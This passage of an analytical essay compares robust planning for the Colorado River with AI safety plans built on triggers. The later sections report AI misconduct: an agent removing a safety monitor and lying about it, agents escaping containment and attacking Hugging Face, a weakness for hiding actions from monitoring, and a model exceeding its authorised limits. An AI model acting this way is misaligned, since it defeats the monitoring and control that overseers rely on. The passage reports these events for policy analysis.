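The Bureau of Reclamation replies that the percentages are for comparing options, not estimating the chances of success, and that the conditions in which an option fails don't depend on any one set of futures being correct. This is a good reply for a physical limit, such as the flow below which a reservoir must empty, but it is less convincing for the 11.9 maf threshold. Analysts chose such thresholds so that about 90% of the futures they classed as successes really were successes, and a different mix of futures could have produced a different threshold. The worst drought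 on record was only 0.1 maf below this one. The exact threshold hardly matters here, though, because recent flows have been far lower.

People can also have political disputes over which futures to consider. Some experts and water managers thought the flow estimates in the January 2026 draft did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough*.

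Planners can reduce the problem by considering probabilities only at the end. Bloom's 30% figure, for example, is how likely a severe decline would have to be for the listed projects to be inadequate. He didn't have to estimate how likely the decline was, and people who disagree about the climate can each compare the figure with their own estimate.

### Acceptable everywhere, best nowhere

A strategy that does acceptably well in every future may not do very well in any of them. In the earlier example of a government choosing how to release a technology, a staged release was not the best option in either the good future or the bad one. Critics worry that planners who look for robust strategies will keep choosing such compromises and miss large benefits.

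This matters more when people have fewer chances. An investor with shares in 50 start-ups can afford 40 failures if a few of the others earn very large returns, and would do badly by choosing only companies that were sure to survive. People who depend on the Colorado River have only one river, so they can't make up for a shortage with the extra water they would have had in a different future.

Triggers can reduce what planners give up for robustness, because managers can take extra measures in bad futures and skip them in good ones. Planners can also measure a strategy by its regret, as the minimax regret rule does, so that missed opportunities count against it. But different measures of robustness can rank the same strategies differently, and Marchau and colleagues accept that none is best in all circumstances. The people involved still have to decide what result they would accept and how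 much they would give up to get it.

### Surprises outside the simulations

Simulating more futures doesn't help if they all share the same false assumption. An early use of robust decision making compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner energy technologies. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and its main results varied more than tenfold. A combination of taxes and subsidies did well across a wide range of futures. To exclude absurd results, the researchers had sensibly assumed that no new technology would spread faster than the fastest on record, but this meant the simulations didn't test how the policies would do if one did.

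The range of futures in Bloom's analysis of the Colorado included the low flows, with some futures averaging less than 11 million acre-feet a year for half a century. But the study varied river flow, demand and reservoir operations, not the condition of the dams. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) mentions new risks to the infrastructure at Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell.

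Defenders of these methods can reply that a single forecast leaves out even more, and that planners can add protection that works whatever the cause, such as a year's supply of stored water.

### Evidence that the methods help

There is little direct evidence that these methods lead to better results than ordinary planning. Marchau and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people often make better decisions with well-structured aids. That research supports careful planning in general, but it doesn't show that testing thousands of futures works better than a good forecast with a safety margin. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019), Lempert says the method's impact and effectiveness still need to be evaluated more extensively.

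Bloom's results show that earlier triggers would have prevented many shortages in the model, but the model did not include lawsuits or failed negotiations. The evidence that people find the methods usable is better. By November 2025, 791 people had registered for a website where they could test their own rules for the Colorado, and had created 356 strategies. Some of this work shaped the options in the government's draft.

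The river's condition is not a fair test of the methods. The rules that failed to stop the reservoirs' decline date from 2007, before the fifty-year study began, and nobody knows what the states would have done without that study. Researchers could learn more by giving several teams the same planning problem from the past, with only the information available at the time. Some teams would plan from a single forecast and others from many futures, and their plans would then be compared with what happened next. The researchers would need many such problems, because one lucky forecast could decide a single comparison.

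Even a perfect comparison of options can't find a good one if none exists. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stop the reservoirs from falling.

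## How plans for advanced AI have used ranges and triggers

Policy researchers and AI developers have both written plans that rely on ranges and triggers, and events in 2026 tested several of the developers' triggers. Unlike managers on the Colorado River, who can measure how much water passes a gauge, people who plan for advanced AI still have to decide what to measure, and the companies they are watching hold most of the data.

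### Forecasts as scenarios

In their RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use the forecasts to build scenarios instead of arguing about which date is right. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have serious consequences. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to prepare in the same way for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years.

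A common argument for concentrating on early AGI is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will still have useful testing laboratories and trained staff. Sarma and colleagues reply that preparing early can also do harm. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions they discourage. The argument could also justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

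They therefore give priority to measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. The right time for other measures depends on the kind of policy:

| Policy | When to act | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | When tests show a dangerous capability, even before release | Officials need access to unreleased models |
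| Support for research and talent | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Programmes take years to pay off, so stopping and starting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Benefit and retraining schemes take years to set up, and job losses could be sudden |

Sarma and colleagues also suggest that plans assuming AGI is far away be reconsidered if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against responding automatically to such events. AI has already passed professional examinations and surpassed tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Under their proposal, a government would only have to reconsider its plans, and could still do nothing. An automatic response could be worse if the threshold were badly chosen,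 for example if one wet winter had committed London to building a new Thames barrier.

The RAND review discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of its drafting. Human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, a standard its own drafting falls somewhat short of. This doesn't make its arguments wrong, and readers can check them.

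The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a range for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This range is so wide that almost no outcome could refute it, but it is still a useful warning to anyone whose plan works only if progress slows.

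### Preparing for many kinds of crisis

A government can also ask what it would need to be able to do in a crisis, without estimating how likely the crisis is. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapt this approach from defence and emergency planning to AI. They cite Britain's experience with pandemics as a reason not to plan around the most likely threat. Influenza was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, which occurred with Covid-19.

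Their method works as follows:

1. Planners choose broad kinds of crisis. The pilot study used loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI.
2. For each kind, they choose three questions with two possible answers, such as whether anyone intends the outcome. They look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers.
3. They list what a government might have to do, pairing an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make one capability. The list has 65.
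4. They rate each capability in each scenario. Is it relevant? Could a competent government manage it without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
5. They choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts if it is relevant, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under this rule and most of the others. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, which these two rarely could. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

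In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot were indispensable. If a government had a 90% chance of carrying out each of the 12, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of carrying out all of them. Improving one capability would therefore help much less than improving them all.

These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and the paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that weighting scenarios equally lets the choice of scenarios affect the ranking. An American list of 15 emergencies had this problem because 12 involved terrorism. A government can use the method to decide which capabilities it needs but not when to fund them, because the method includes no triggers.

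Analysts could use computer models to test AI policies in thousands of futures, as they tested water policies for the Colorado River using robust decision making. They might vary factors such as whether China blockades Taiwan, whether the island's chip factories survive, and how many chips the United States has stored. Six such factors with four possibilities each would give 4,096 futures. But reservoir models use the rule that water flowing in must stay, flow out or evaporate, and nobody has an equally reliable rule for how governments and AI companies will react. If several policy groups adapted the same model, their analyses would also share its mistakes.

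### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

AI developers' safety frameworks are plans with triggers. They contain if-then commitments that require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen.

The highest risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical." According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself would write.

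On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might be at this level. Later that month it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI used the time to make its research systems more secure and expand its monitoring, and said the higher standards had caused significant costs and delays.

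On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI still began releasing Astra within days, but because of the designation it gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities, which were the model's most dangerous.

OpenAI argues for restricted release because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. In November it gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, another Critical model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It had also helped them develop ways to exploit 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Software makers can fix flaws that OpenAI reports to them, but someone with a stolen copy of the model could use the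 same abilities to do a lot of damage. The case for release therefore depends on how well OpenAI can control access.

### Measuring a trigger

It would be hard to tell when either of RAND's triggers had occurred. To find out whether AI can complete projects that take people several weeks, researchers need to know how long people take. Having three experts try each of 50 two-week projects would take 300 weeks of skilled work, or about six years for one person. The result might still be as imprecise as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

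To use the other trigger, people would have to agree on what half of AI research means. Suppose AI does 90% of the coding and 10% of everything else. If coding takes up 40% of researchers' hours, AI does 42% of the work. But if coding accounts for 70% of the tasks on a list, AI does 66% of them. The trigger would be reached when counting tasks but not hours. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to track automation, but accept that they may be reluctant to share the figures.

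Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more exact measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026. It measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.91), and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%. A small improvement in prediction can therefore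 accompany a large change in what a model can do. He says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that will appear next.

Companies can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same page. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second model would have crossed a limit of 0.70, although both predict the page equally well.

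Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from its private computer code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki acknowledges that models become more capable when they reason step by step before answering, which does not lower their perplexity. A model could therefore gain a dangerous ability without getting closer to the limit.

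In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes the view that it is better than computing power alone, because developers are learning to get more from the same computers and a limit on computing power would not account for that progress.

Unlike rivers, AI systems can also interfere with attempts to measure them. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to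 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Acting in time

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, weeks before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. The Critical threshold is based on what a model can do. Whether agents escape from a test also depends on how they behave and how well the company contains them, so OpenAI could not have used the threshold to predict the escape.

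A second escape led to another pause in September. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its systems. They found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The pause led to repairs that might prevent further escapes.

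OpenAI has also set a trigger that works much faster than its capability thresholds. Automated systems inspect what models do with their tools, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when the systems find something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain, and an unnecessary pause does little harm. However, the two steps can take an hour, in which an agent could do serious damage. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

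Triggers for long projects have to allow time to prepare, as with the Thames walls. Suppose developers agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70 without a better way to monitor AI, and that this would take 18 months to develop. If scores were falling by 0.04 a year, they would need to start work at 0.76. If scores were falling twice as fast, they would need to start at 0.82, a level that OpenAI's models have already passed. These rates are invented, but OpenAI says its progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. A developer that started too late could still keep to the limit by waiting at 0.70, but competitors might catch up in the meantime.

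Some protections don't depend on choosing the right threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of them, including isolated research environments, close monitoring of models inside the company and safeguards that block misuse by customers. OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

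### Who can change the rules

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown under the new policy depends on whether rivals take safety measures that others can verify. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

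Kaplan's argument has some force, because a careful company that stops may leave the lead to a less careful one. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, nobody will stop. A promise to pause was also most valuable when competition made it hard to keep, so dropping it because of competition removed much of its purpose. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody outside a company can verify or enforce its commitments.

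Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. Planners should revise triggers when they learn something important, as the Environment Agency did when it brought forward the deadline for raising London's flood defences, but a company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to restrict it invites suspicion. OpenAI's changes that summer included stricter monitoring and security, whereas Anthropic had removed an obligation. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if companies had to publish their reasons and get an independent body's approval before weakening a rule.

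Anthropic then slowed down without a trigger. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, which Amodei described as holding the company to a higher standard. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

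Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

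Mengesha and colleagues had argued that a company with duties to shareholders can't bear the cost of restraint alone. Anthropic accepted at least some of that cost 11 days after its shares began trading. But a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses, and six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause.

Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of its benefits and because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Pachocki's common limits would also bind competitors, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the safety milestone,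 how to measure it or who would check it.

Outside enforcement would prevent companies from excusing themselves if regulators could test models, order a company to stop and respond if it refused. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before a crisis. A national law also wouldn't bind developers abroad. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If he is right, American regulators could impose a delay of a few months without giving up the lead, but a much longer delay would probably require an agreement with China.
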